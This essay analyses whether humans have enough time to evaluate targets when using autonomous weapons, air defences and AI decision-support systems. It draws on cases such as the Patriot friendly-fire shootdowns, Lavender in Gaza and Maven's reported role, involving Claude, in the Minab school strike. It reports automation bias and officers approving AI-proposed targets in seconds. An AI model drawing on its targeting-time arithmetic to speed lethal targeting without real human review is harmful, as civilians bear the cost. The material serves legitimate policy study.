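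The ICRC says users must make all the legal assessments before launch, because it holds that only humans can determine whether an attack is lawful, and nobody intervenes after activation. It therefore treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation. The munition in the valley falls outside the ICRC's definition because it needs approval, but the argument is still relevant to how much of the evaluation people can do in advance.

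On this view, the user should need no time to evaluate targets after launch. But the user has more to evaluate beforehand, because they must consider anything that could trigger a strike anywhere in the valley while the weapon is active. They can't do that while the road is open, so the ICRC's view is that they should not launch. The ICRC wants a treaty to limit autonomous weapons to striking objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, and within restricted areas and periods. It also thinks attackers should keep gathering information during the attack where feasible, and that users should be able to monitor the weapons and switch them off in time.

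Sari replies that no user can complete the assessment at launch, because there is no particular tank yet to classify. The proportionality assessment must also wait, since it depends on where that tank is and what is around it. The nine o'clock survey is therefore evidence for a later judgment and cannot replace it. Even in the closed valley, the operator still has to do the last ten seconds of work, and if the road is open, the full 45 seconds.

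If the operator cannot do that work in time, Sari sees three ways to comply with the law. The weapon can send its information to humans and wait for their assessment, which slows the attack. Software can make the assessment, although almost everyone agrees that present systems cannot make the judgments that proportionality requires. Or the weapon can break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property, which makes it much less useful. The ICRC's premise is that only humans may make the legal assessments. Sari objects that this would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, because one of the assessments is impossible until the weapon has chosen a target. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not.

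Sari is right that nobody can identify a tank before it appears, but the ICRC's example of a closed valley is a good answer. If nothing there except enemy tanks could trigger the weapon, and the expected harm would be acceptable wherever in the valley it struck, then a user who has checked the valley has in effect checked every possible target, as long as the valley stays closed. Vincent Boulanin, Laura Bruun and Netta Goussac left open how long an advance assessment remains valid in a 2021 report that Sari cites. A single figure would probably be misleading, because a house's recorded position can stay accurate for months, while a count of people on an open road may be wrong before the weapon arrives.

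### Letting a machine do the evaluation

Sari argues that Article 57 does not require a person to do the work that remains after launch. A machine could perform all four elements of verification if it were reliable enough and if the military advantage lost by waiting for a human would outweigh the protection gained. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues more generally that the rules on precautions "prescribe a particular analysis that must be completed" and do not require human judgment. In his view, the standard should be the best possible application of the law, not just the best a human could achieve.

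States disagree about whether the law requires human control over selecting and engaging targets. Greece and Germany hold that it requires some. Jensen cites Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that there is nothing intrinsically valuable about operating a weapon manually. Jensen also quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who questions what examples of a proportionate attack a machine-learning system could learn from, since it would need precise labels and terms such as "excessive" are vague by design. Jensen regards such problems as technological and conceptual limits, not legal obstacles.

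The doubt is stronger for some parts of the evaluation than for others. Sari compares the Harpy, which recognises a hostile radar by the emissions that make it a target, with a weapon modelled on the Israeli SPICE-250 bomb, which recognises objects by features it has learned from examples. The second weapon is reliable only to the extent that those features correlate with being a lawful target. A machine of this kind might well confirm in a fraction of a second that an object is a tank, but it is more doubtful that it could judge whether destroying the tank is worth a family's lives.

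If the machine's work counted towards the time test, good enough software would reduce the time the operator needs to zero. The weapon would then pass the test even if the operator approved every target without looking. To serve its purpose, the test must count only evaluation by humans. This is compatible with Jensen's legal argument, because an attack could be effectively autonomous and still comply with Article 57.

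Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders make their judgments in advance, when they are not hurried. They would draw up an "advance control directive" that governs what a weapon does while humans cannot intervene, much as patients use an advance care directive to record what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. Before signing, a commander would consult experts and work with the system in trials and simulations. Engineers would slow down the simulation of a very fast system so that the commander could follow each of its decisions. The commander would then be responsible for what the weapon does under the directive, unless others had withheld relevant information.

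In the valley, a directive might allow attacks on tanks between ten and eleven o'clock, but only if no civilian is within 200 metres. The commander has then already decided how to weigh the harm, which saves the operator 15 of the 45 seconds needed when the road is open. Someone or something must still confirm that the object is a tank and check for people nearby. The operator needs 30 seconds to do this, ten more than are available.

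Devitt admits that the medical precedent is not encouraging. Much evidence shows that care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change quickly and in ways that are hard to plan for. Devitt hopes that directives for machines will do better, since engineers can restrict what a machine does and it will not change its mind as a patient might. These restrictions make the weapon more predictable, but they don't make events in the valley more predictable. When something unexpected happens to a patient, relatives and doctors are at the bedside to interpret the care directive, but an operator with 20 seconds is poorly placed to do the same for a weapon's directive.

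## Seconds to decide in air and missile defence

When a missile is heading for a ship, how long the crew has to decide depends on how far away the radar first detects the missile, how fast it is flying, and how long the ship's own weapon takes to reach it.

### The time an incoming missile leaves

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the water, so the curve of the Earth hides it until it is fairly close. A radar can see it from roughly 4.12 × (√a + √m) kilometres away, where a and m are the heights of the radar antenna and the missile in metres. With the antenna at 20 metres and the missile at 5, that is about 28 kilometres.

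The crew cannot spend the missile's whole flight deciding. The system first needs a few seconds to turn radar echoes into a track, a record of the object's position, speed and course. The interceptor must then hit the missile before it gets so close that the wreckage could still strike the ship, and it needs time to fly there. The available time is therefore

A = (D − M) / v − T − F

where D is the detection range, M the minimum intercept range, v the missile's speed, T the tracking time and F the interceptor's flight time to the minimum range. Suppose that M is 4 km and that T and F are 6 seconds each. These inputs are illustrative and do not describe a particular ship.

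| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fly from 28 km to 4 km | 80 s | 26.7 s |
| Tracking time | −6 s | −6 s |
| Interceptor flight time | −6 s | −6 s |
| Available time | 68 s | 14.7 s |

The faster missile is three times as fast but leaves only about a fifth as much time to decide, because tracking and interception still take 12 seconds. Raising the antenna to 40 metres would add about 25 seconds against the slower missile but only 8 or 9 against the faster one.

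### What the operator does in each mode

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a warship's last defence against missiles. In manual mode it finds and tracks the target, and the operator authorises firing. In automatic mode the operator switches it on and supervises, and it fires at anything that meets its programmed criteria unless someone stops it. The British government told Parliament in 2014 that a human must authorise weapons release with Phalanx. That could mean approving each burst, or only switching the gun to automatic.

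Aegis connects the radar, computers and missiles of American cruisers and destroyers. The radar tracks aircraft and missiles, the crew in the combat information centre identifies them, and the captain or an officer acting for the captain decides whether to fire. Crews can also let Aegis engage targets automatically in certain circumstances.

The Patriot's two operators sit in a command vehicle, the only part of the battery that people control directly. In semi-automatic mode, the computer helps them, but they decide whether to fire. In automatic mode, they put the system into "ready" status when they hear of an incoming threat, and then have only a few seconds to veto a launch. American forces used the automatic mode in both Gulf wars.

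*Meaning-less Human Control*, a 2021 study of air defence by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, reports that many close-in systems take only about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode. The study uses this response time as a rough indicator of how little control the operator has. It is a good indicator in automatic mode, where the weapon may fire after six seconds even if the crew could safely have waited for a minute. But if the operator has to approve the attack, a faster system leaves the operator more of the available time to decide.

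### Friendly aircraft taken for missiles

On 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A symbol on an American Patriot crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew fired and killed both airmen. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry.

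The inquiry blamed a long chain of failures:

- The Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq had, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.
- The rules of engagement did not stop the crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.
- The US Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not concentrated on recognising false alarms.
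- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.
- The battery lacked one set of IFF codes, and the Tornado's own IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about.
- Planners had not allowed for the Patriot batteries when they set the return route, and the instructions on flying without IFF were misleading.

The inquiry also calls the battery "autonomous", but in the sense that it was cut off from its headquarters, and soldiers decided to fire. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's own investigation found that they had acted in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence.

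A minute is a long time in air defence. With a working link to headquarters, it might have been enough to find out that the track was a returning Tornado. Without the link, the crew had no quick way to find this out, so the engagement probably fails the time test, though more because of the missing equipment than the speed of the supposed missile. The inquiry also found that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so waiting could have saved the airmen even if the crew hadn't used the time to evaluate the target. But a crew that waits when the missile is real may lose its radar and perhaps be killed.

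Eleven days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile. The command centre ordered one battery to launch status, and the battery fired two interceptors. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an NBC story from the time copied on NBC News Clone, quotes the inquiry's summary as saying that the centre "had to quickly launch a countermissile" and that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining launch status. The story does not give the time the command centre had to decide. The second battery's report seemed to confirm the first's, but the confirmation was weak if both batteries relied on the same kind of software.

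The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined both incidents. It judged the Patriot's defence against ballistic missiles a substantial success, but criticised IFF's poor performance and the lack of a shared air picture. It also thought that the system's largely automatic operation, with crews who had learned to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks better than this war. In 30 days, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, a ratio the board put at 4,000 friendly objects to each enemy one.

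At that ratio, even a very accurate system produces many false alarms. A system that recognised every enemy missile and mistook only one friendly sortie in 4,000 for a missile would raise about ten false alarms and nine correct ones. An operator who trusted every alarm would be wrong about half the time. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

More than twenty years later, an Aegis crew made a similar mistake. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American jets returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. The cruiser's crew had identified the first jet as an anti-ship missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni rebel group, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship's IFF was not working properly, and the sailors on watch did not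 know it. Navy investigators still held the captain responsible and concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available.

The two launches came within about a minute, but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). People were making the decisions on the Gettysburg, and they still took minutes to stop. A weapon that fires by itself can go on attacking while its supervisor realises that something is wrong, works out what to do and gets the order through, as Scharre (2016) explains in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. A veto window of a few seconds is of little use to an organisation that reacts this slowly.

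### Has human control become "meaningless"?

Bode and Watts argue that problems like these are widespread. They used manufacturers' and ministries' publications, think-tank reports, news stories and existing databases to catalogue 28 air defence systems, which at least sixty states have operated. For each system they looked for information on its response time, the number of targets it can handle at once, and how upgrades had changed the operator's work. They also studied four sets of failures: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the destruction of three airliners, over the Persian Gulf in 1988, Ukraine in 2014 and Tehran in 2020.

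Bode and Watts call human control of air defence systems "meaningless" for two reasons. Operators cannot deliberate, because the systems are too fast and complex and demand too much of them. Control has also come to mean less over the decades, as each upgrade automated another task and left operators watching a process they no longer fully understood. Bode and Watts fear that armed forces have quietly come to treat this minor role as normal, while diplomats are still discussing what human control should require.

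The Patriot inquiries support much of this. The study is weaker evidence of how common the problem is, because it chose cases that ended in disaster. The study also notes that the rules under which crews use these systems are often secret. Not all of its cases involve an operator who has no time and defers to the machine.

In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. About four minutes passed between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but crew members told the captain it was descending towards the ship. The system had automatically given the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing elsewhere in the Gulf, and the captain did not know about the change. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides,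 had the same radar data and decided that the aircraft was not behaving like an attacker.

The comparison with the Sides suggests that a calm crew could have evaluated the airliner in the time available, though it isn't quite fair, because the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats and the Sides was not. The Pentagon's investigation called the captain's decision window extremely short, and stress and a confusing display probably made it feel shorter. I would therefore not count the Vincennes as a clear failure of the time test, though it is certainly a failure of human control.

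### Open sea, airliners and towns

Air defences seem to fail the time test regularly, yet most states accept them, and some want legal exemptions for defensive systems. Supporters of the test can answer that an operator needs very little time to evaluate a missile over open sea.

The missile in the earlier example flies at 900 metres a second, five metres above the water. Almost nothing else does, so a competent operator might need 5 seconds to confirm what it is. The operator needs no time to judge its military significance, because everyone aboard knew beforehand that a missile about to hit the ship was worth destroying. Checking for other ships and aircraft in the line of fire might take another 4 seconds. The operator would then need 9 seconds and has 14.7, so the engagement passes the test. By this test, states are right to accept Phalanx at sea.

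The margin is small, however. If two such missiles arrive together and one operator has to evaluate both, the operator has about 7 seconds for each, and the engagement fails the time test. States would be unlikely to give up the gun for that reason, since they might lose the ship without it, and failing the test would not by itself make it wrong to fire.

Identification takes much longer near civilian air traffic. The operator may have to check the aircraft's transponder signal, compare its course with known flight paths, call it on the radio and wait for an answer. If that takes 40 seconds, the 14.7 seconds in the example is far too short. Radar can detect an airliner at cruising height from much farther away than a sea-skimming missile, so the operator usually has more warning, but this advantage disappears close to an airport. The designers of Aegis gave it a long-range radar partly to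 give crews more time to judge, and the Vincennes lost most of that benefit by operating near the airfield from which Flight 655 took off.

The crew that shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176 people, had even less time. Iranian forces were expecting American cruise missiles, and because their Tor-M1 system had a short-range radar, the operator had about ten seconds to interpret the data. According to the Iranian account, the operator tried to get authorisation but could not reach headquarters. The aircraft's speed, height and position in a civilian corridor all pointed to an airliner, but the operator would have needed time and a connection to air traffic data to recognise this.

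Armed forces can do some of this work in advance by loading flight paths into the system, closing airspace, or setting safe corridors for returning aircraft, as the Defense Science Board recommended after 2003. If the corridors work and everyone keeps to them, the operator needs less time. But a crew that relies on them may not have enough time to identify an airliner that takes off late or an aircraft whose IFF fails.

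Over a town, the operator also has to consider where stray rounds and wreckage will fall. Phalanx can fire self-destructing rounds, which makes stray shots less dangerous, but the wreckage of the incoming missile still comes down. Intercepting a missile aimed at an apartment block will usually be worth this risk. If the missile is going to land in a field, shooting it down over the suburbs may do more harm than letting it through. A computer can quickly predict where the missile or its wreckage would land, but someone still has to judge the risks, either during the attack or in advance by deciding where the system may intercept.

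The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, suggested in 2020 that Phalanx and Iron Dome seem to remain under meaningful human control. Bode and Watts report that it gave three reasons: the systems operate within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, they target munitions rather than people, and a human can override them. The first two help explain why the operator may need little time, but they hold only if the target really is a munition. The third is the weakest, because an override adds nothing if the operator has no time to use it.

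### Guns against drones

Cheap drones have brought the same problem to small units on land. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, which detects and tracks drones and automatically aims a firearm at them, according to *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a JURIST commentary by the lawyer Elliot Winter. Even with automatic aiming, a marine might have to authorise each burst, or might only watch and be able to stop the gun. Winter favours continuous supervision with the ability to intervene.

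Drones are slower than missiles, but soldiers tend to notice them late. Suppose the gun detects a drone 800 metres away, flying at 40 metres a second, and must hit it at least 100 metres out. The drone covers the 700 metres in 17.5 seconds. If tracking takes 2 seconds and the bullets' flight time is negligible, the marine has about 15 seconds to decide, almost the same as the ship's crew has against the fast missile.

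The marine has more to find out, though. Both sides may be flying similar drones, and a bullet that misses can travel well over a kilometre before it lands. On an empty training range, or in a sector the unit has already cleared, 15 seconds could be plenty. In a village, the marine would have to work out whose drone it is and who is standing behind it, which could easily take longer. This applies whether the gun needs an order to fire or fires unless ordered to stop.

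## Seconds to approve targets proposed by AI

Most targets that AI decision-support systems propose are buildings, vehicles or people that an army could also attack an hour or a day later, whereas a ship's crew has to decide before an incoming missile arrives. How long reviewers can spend on each proposed target depends mainly on how many targets the software proposes and how many people check them.

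### Working hours divided by targets

If n reviewers each work for a time W, and the software proposes K targets, the average time for each target is

t = n × W / K.

O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026, with help from the Pentagon's Maven system. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one person reviewing 1,000 targets without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each. A team has proportionally more:

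| Reviewers | Hours each works | Average time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 86 seconds |
| 10 | 12 | 7 minutes |
| 50 | 12 | 36 minutes |

Reviewers also spend time on proposals they reject. If they rejected one in three, they reviewed 1,500 proposals, and a single reviewer would have had 58 seconds for each. Adding staff doesn't help at a stage that only one person can perform. If the same commander approves every attack, that commander has at most 86 seconds per target, however many analysts prepared the files.

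Before an attack starts, commanders can also use the time needed to check each target to work out how many people they need. If each target needs half an hour of checking on the day, 1,000 targets need 500 hours, or 42 people each working a twelve-hour shift. A headquarters with only ten such people can check 240 targets properly.

The average does not show when people did the checking. Officials had been developing targets in Iran for several years and reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which cites The Washington Post. Suppose 20 reviewers each spent ten hours a day for three weeks on the 1,000 targets, for a total of 4,200 hours. Each target would have received more than four hours of review on average, and the pace of the bombing on the first day would have been the same. The reviewers might also have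 divided their time unevenly, with 40 hours for each of 100 difficult targets and 13 minutes for each of the others.

The 86-second figure is therefore weak evidence of how carefully anyone reviewed the targets in Iran. O'Connor counts 13,000 targets over the first month, and the same calculation gives one reviewer about 200 seconds for each. That is longer, but staff presumably found more of those targets during the war, so they had less earlier work to rely on.

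### From data to approval

Decision-support systems differ, but a target typically passes through these steps:

1. The software gathers data, such as drone video, satellite pictures, phone locations and older intelligence reports, and links the items that concern the same place or person.
2. It gives an object a label, or gives a person a score for how closely their data resemble those of known fighters.
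3. It proposes the objects or people that pass a threshold, often in order of priority.
4. It may add a suggested weapon and an estimate of the incidental effects.
5. Human reviewers check the proposal and approve or reject it.
6. A crew carries out the attack.

Computers can do the first four steps very quickly for thousands of targets, but people still need time to do the human check. Armed forces want to shorten the whole sequence. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) gives the example of ASGARD, a prototype that British forces tested in Estonia in 2025 and presented as a way to cut targeting from hours or days to minutes.

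Some of the time saved used to go into a series of human checks. NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'* lists the intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers, lawyers, commanders and weapons crews who traditionally handled a target, any of whom might have noticed a mistake. Reviewers at the end of a shorter process mostly see what the software selects for display. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a system for ranking targets influences which ones its users look at.

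Commanders have considerable control over the reviewers' workload because they can change the threshold, whereas a ship's captain can't control how many missiles the enemy fires. Lowering the threshold adds targets to the list without any new information, and leaves less time to review each one unless more reviewers are added.

### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known example is Lavender, a program that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with its sister publication Local Call, draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that began in October 2023. According to them, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, searched for these in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million inhabitants,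 and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as potential targets. One officer said that on days when targets ran out, the army lowered the rating required for an attack.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found that the program had correctly identified 90 per cent of them as affiliated with Hamas. From then on, officers could adopt its lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. For alleged junior militants, the only check on identity was whether the person was male, which an officer could tell from a voice. An officer whom the magazine calls B. spent 20 seconds on each person, did dozens a day, and felt he was only "a stamp of approval". A tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" signalled when the person had come home, and the air force then bombed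 the house, subject to a collateral damage check.

This check could catch only one kind of error, the marking of a woman. An officer would not notice if Lavender had marked a male police officer, a man with the same name as a militant, or a militant's brother who had borrowed his phone. If the 10 per cent error rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were on the list by mistake. The rate probably rose when officers lowered the threshold.

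The 20-second figure is one officer's estimate. Human Rights Watch later attributed it to intelligence officers in general, which goes further than the magazine's text. Several of the officers did, however, describe a check that only confirmed the target was male.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies the central claims. In a reply to The Guardian, it wrote that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected collateral damage.

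These accounts are partly compatible, because the military described its rules and the officers described what they did. They conflict on whether the military used a system to predict who was a militant, and the evidence favours the officers. +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that ranks people by their similarity to known militants. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. But *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the military gives access to its systems.

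Much less is known about how officers review proposals from the Gospel, also called Habsora, which marks buildings and other structures. Israel tried it in the 2021 conflict in Gaza, where it and other AI programs identified about 200 targets. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) cites an after-action report which found that the system had plenty of data on targets but lacked data on things that human analysts had decided were not targets. A program trained this way will tend to propose too many targets, so reviewers need more time to remove the mistakes. Officers formally authorise each strike, according to Blanchard and Bruun, but the military has reportedly arranged the process so that a recommendation can quickly lead to an attack. B.'s figure of 20 seconds is for Lavender and can't be used to estimate how long anyone spent reviewing a building.

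Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza, including Lavender and the Gospel, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. More time would help reviewers catch the resulting errors only if they used it to look at other evidence.

The officers seem to have had time for longer checks but given them low priority. If B. checked 60 people a day for 20 seconds each, the checks took 20 minutes. In a ten-hour shift, B. could have spent ten minutes on each person. B. may have had other duties, but another officer told +972 that it was not worth investing manpower and time in a junior militant.

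Ten minutes might still have been too little. Before the war, an officer had to confirm from several sources that a person was a senior militant, find out where the person lived and establish when they were at home. If this takes eight hours for each person, 37,000 people need 296,000 hours, or roughly a thousand officers working ten hours a day for a month. The army could plausibly say that it did not have that many officers, but it could also have attacked fewer people. Waiting is risky, since a militant left alone may fight the next day, but the army had more time than a crew that will lose its ship in 15 seconds.

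B.'s 20 seconds therefore do not settle whether the attacks pass the time test. They pass if ten minutes was enough to evaluate each person and the officers were free to take that long, even though nobody evaluated the targets, but they fail if each person needed a day and the officers had to keep up with their commanders' demands. According to B., superiors shouted at the officers to bring them more targets, so the officers may really have lacked time, even though the army had created the shortage.

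### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data, according to NDTV. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that American forces used it to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons for them. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said that AI tools helped staff go through vast amounts of data in seconds, according to The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era*.

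Maven also incorporates Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude does not directly create targets and instead works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

On the first day of the war, an American attack hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) reports at least 156 people killed, including 120 children, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports at least 175. President Trump at first blamed Iran, but a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States responsible.

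Press reports trace the mistake to outdated information. The school stood on land once occupied by a naval unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and American records still classified it as a military site. Staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets before the war, and it became a recommended target for the first day, according to NDTV's report on a Bloomberg investigation. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but nobody saw the note, partly because the military's computer systems did not share information. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven's AI.

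Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported that a chatbot such as Claude apparently had no decisive role in choosing the target.

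The Pentagon has not publicly settled the matter. In October, officials said the full investigation had been nearly complete for several months, but advisers to the defence secretary planned to hold back the report until after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The elections were on 3 November, and the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor.

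No published account establishes how long anyone spent reviewing the school, but there was plenty of time to do it. More than six years had passed since the analyst's note, the site was on a list before the war began, and the target was a fixed building. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that recent satellite imagery would clearly have identified the building as a school, and that such systems can flag old data and prompt staff to check again. Lawfare likewise considers bad data the likely cause and calls for institutions to commit to using the tools responsibly.

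In Minab the earlier work was no longer valid, so it could not save reviewers any time. A reviewer who trusted the old classification could have thought 86 seconds was ample, because little seemed left to check. If reviewers first saw the target on the day of the attack, the engagement may well have failed the test without anyone noticing. If they had weeks, as the reports suggest, it probably passed, and the people responsible for the data and the review did not use the time they had. But with hundreds of new locations to examine, a small team could have run short of time for each target even over several weeks. Only the Pentagon's staffing records and the reviewers' accounts could show whether this happened.

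### Does decision-support software count?

Human Rights Watch has asked states to ensure that life-and-death decisions are not "de facto automated". It also wants them to stop using AI as a basis for targeting decisions until they have adopted adequate rules. It argues that people who use such systems may lack the time or information to form their own judgment, or may not take the time, and then in effect rely on the software. Like the ICRC, it holds that choosing a faster method does not excuse an army from taking precautions.

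Yet the same briefing excludes autonomous weapons from its scope, and Human Rights Watch wants a separate treaty to regulate them. By its account, therefore, software can automate the decision to attack without making a weapon autonomous. The time test goes further, because under it the weapon's use would count as "autonomous".

Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support systems for a different reason. They argue that an autonomous weapon carries out a decision that people have made only in general terms, whereas the users of a decision-support system decide about the particular target. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, made a similar point about Minab. NDTV reported him as saying that a human had decided and AI had helped.

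Lavender is the hardest case for this distinction. If the officers' account is accurate, their check removed some women from the program's list but no men. An officer formally made each decision, but the general decision to attack everyone above a certain rating had already determined almost all of them. This looks very much like Blanchard and Bruun's description of an autonomous weapon. They concede as much in principle, since they regard a strict line between the categories as a policy choice. They also think that, around the moment of attack, a system's classification should depend on how forces use it.

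It is less clear which weapon would be autonomous. The officers said the air force preferred unguided bombs for junior militants, and nobody would call an unguided bomb autonomous. Someone still had to examine the expected collateral damage, and a crew had to drop the bomb, perhaps many hours after B. spent 20 seconds on the name. Draft rules for autonomous weapons would also fit this case badly, because limiting how long a weapon may stay active, or requiring that someone can switch it off in time, does little to improve a database of suspects.

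Supporters of the time test can reply that it classifies how a weapon is used, so they don't have to call the bomb itself autonomous. This reply works well when an approval immediately launches a missile, as in the invented rocket-launcher case. The software, the button and the missile then work as one system, and the time before the launch is the only time anyone has to evaluate the target. When several people and many hours separate the approval from the attack, "automated decision" is a more accurate description, because it identifies the step to which people contributed almost nothing. Calling the whole operation autonomous would also draw attention away from the commanders who set the threshold and dropped the requirement to check.

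The time test covers only officers who lack the time to evaluate a target. Under that test alone, an army could avoid the label "effectively autonomous" by allowing ten minutes for each name and letting its officers approve after 20 seconds. Human Rights Watch would still object, because its concern covers officers who have time but don't take it. To prove that this was happening, though, investigators would need records of how long the officers spent and what they looked at.

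## What experiments show about judgment under time pressure

The time test assumes that an operator with too little time cannot evaluate a target properly, and that an operator with enough time can. Researchers have tested parts of both assumptions, mostly on students, doctors and the general public. Their results support the first assumption better than the second.

### Accuracy, time and the ceiling

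People who decide faster usually make more mistakes. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off, and a common explanation is that the brain collects evidence gradually, so an early decision rests on less of it. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, list the usual ways of coping with a deadline. People work faster, concentrate on whatever seems most important, or leave some information out, as when an operator studies a vehicle but never looks at the courtyard behind it. They may also stick to one familiar method even if it works badly.

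For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a vehicle is a rocket launcher, a simple curve describes the trade-off:

p = 0.5 + (c − 0.5) × (1 − e^(−(t − d)/τ))

Here p is the chance of a correct answer after t seconds, starting from a guess that is right half the time. The delay before any evidence can affect the answer is d. Even a fully attentive person takes about half a second to see a problem and act on it, as Cummings, a former US Navy pilot, notes in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). The ceiling, c, is the best accuracy the evidence allows, and τ determines how slowly the operator approaches it. With invented values of 2 seconds for d, 10 seconds for τ and 95 per cent for c, the curve gives:

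| Time to decide | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 62% |
| 10 seconds | 75% |
| 20 seconds | 88% |
| 40 seconds | 94% |
| 80 seconds | 95% |

Accuracy rises gradually along this curve, with no threshold at which evaluation becomes possible, so the time required depends on how certain the operator needs to be. Operators need 13 seconds to reach 80 per cent accuracy and 24 seconds to reach 90 per cent, and they can't reach 96 per cent however long they look. With a legal minimum of five seconds, they would do little better than guess.

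Training and a clearer display can make the operator faster, but only better evidence raises the maximum accuracy the operator can reach. Halving τ, for example, would let the operator reach 90 per cent in 13 seconds instead of 24.

Most of the experiments below compare two deadlines, or a deadline with no deadline. They can show that accuracy falls when people have less time, but they test too few time limits to show how accuracy changes across the full range.

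### Fast and deliberate reasoning

Sharkey instead attributes hurried mistakes to automatic reasoning that the operator has no time to correct by deliberating. If this is right, there could be something like a threshold after all, because an operator with very little time would never begin to deliberate.

Sharkey presents the distinction between automatic and deliberative reasoning as well established. Psychologists broadly agree that some judgments take more effort than others, but they dispute whether two separate systems produce them. Critics point out that the supposed marks of automatic thinking, such as being fast, effortless, unconscious and prone to error, often occur separately. A skilled driver, for example, can brake quickly and still know why. Some critics prefer a continuum, with no definite point at which deliberation starts. Defenders often reply that they mean two types of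 process, not two systems in the brain.

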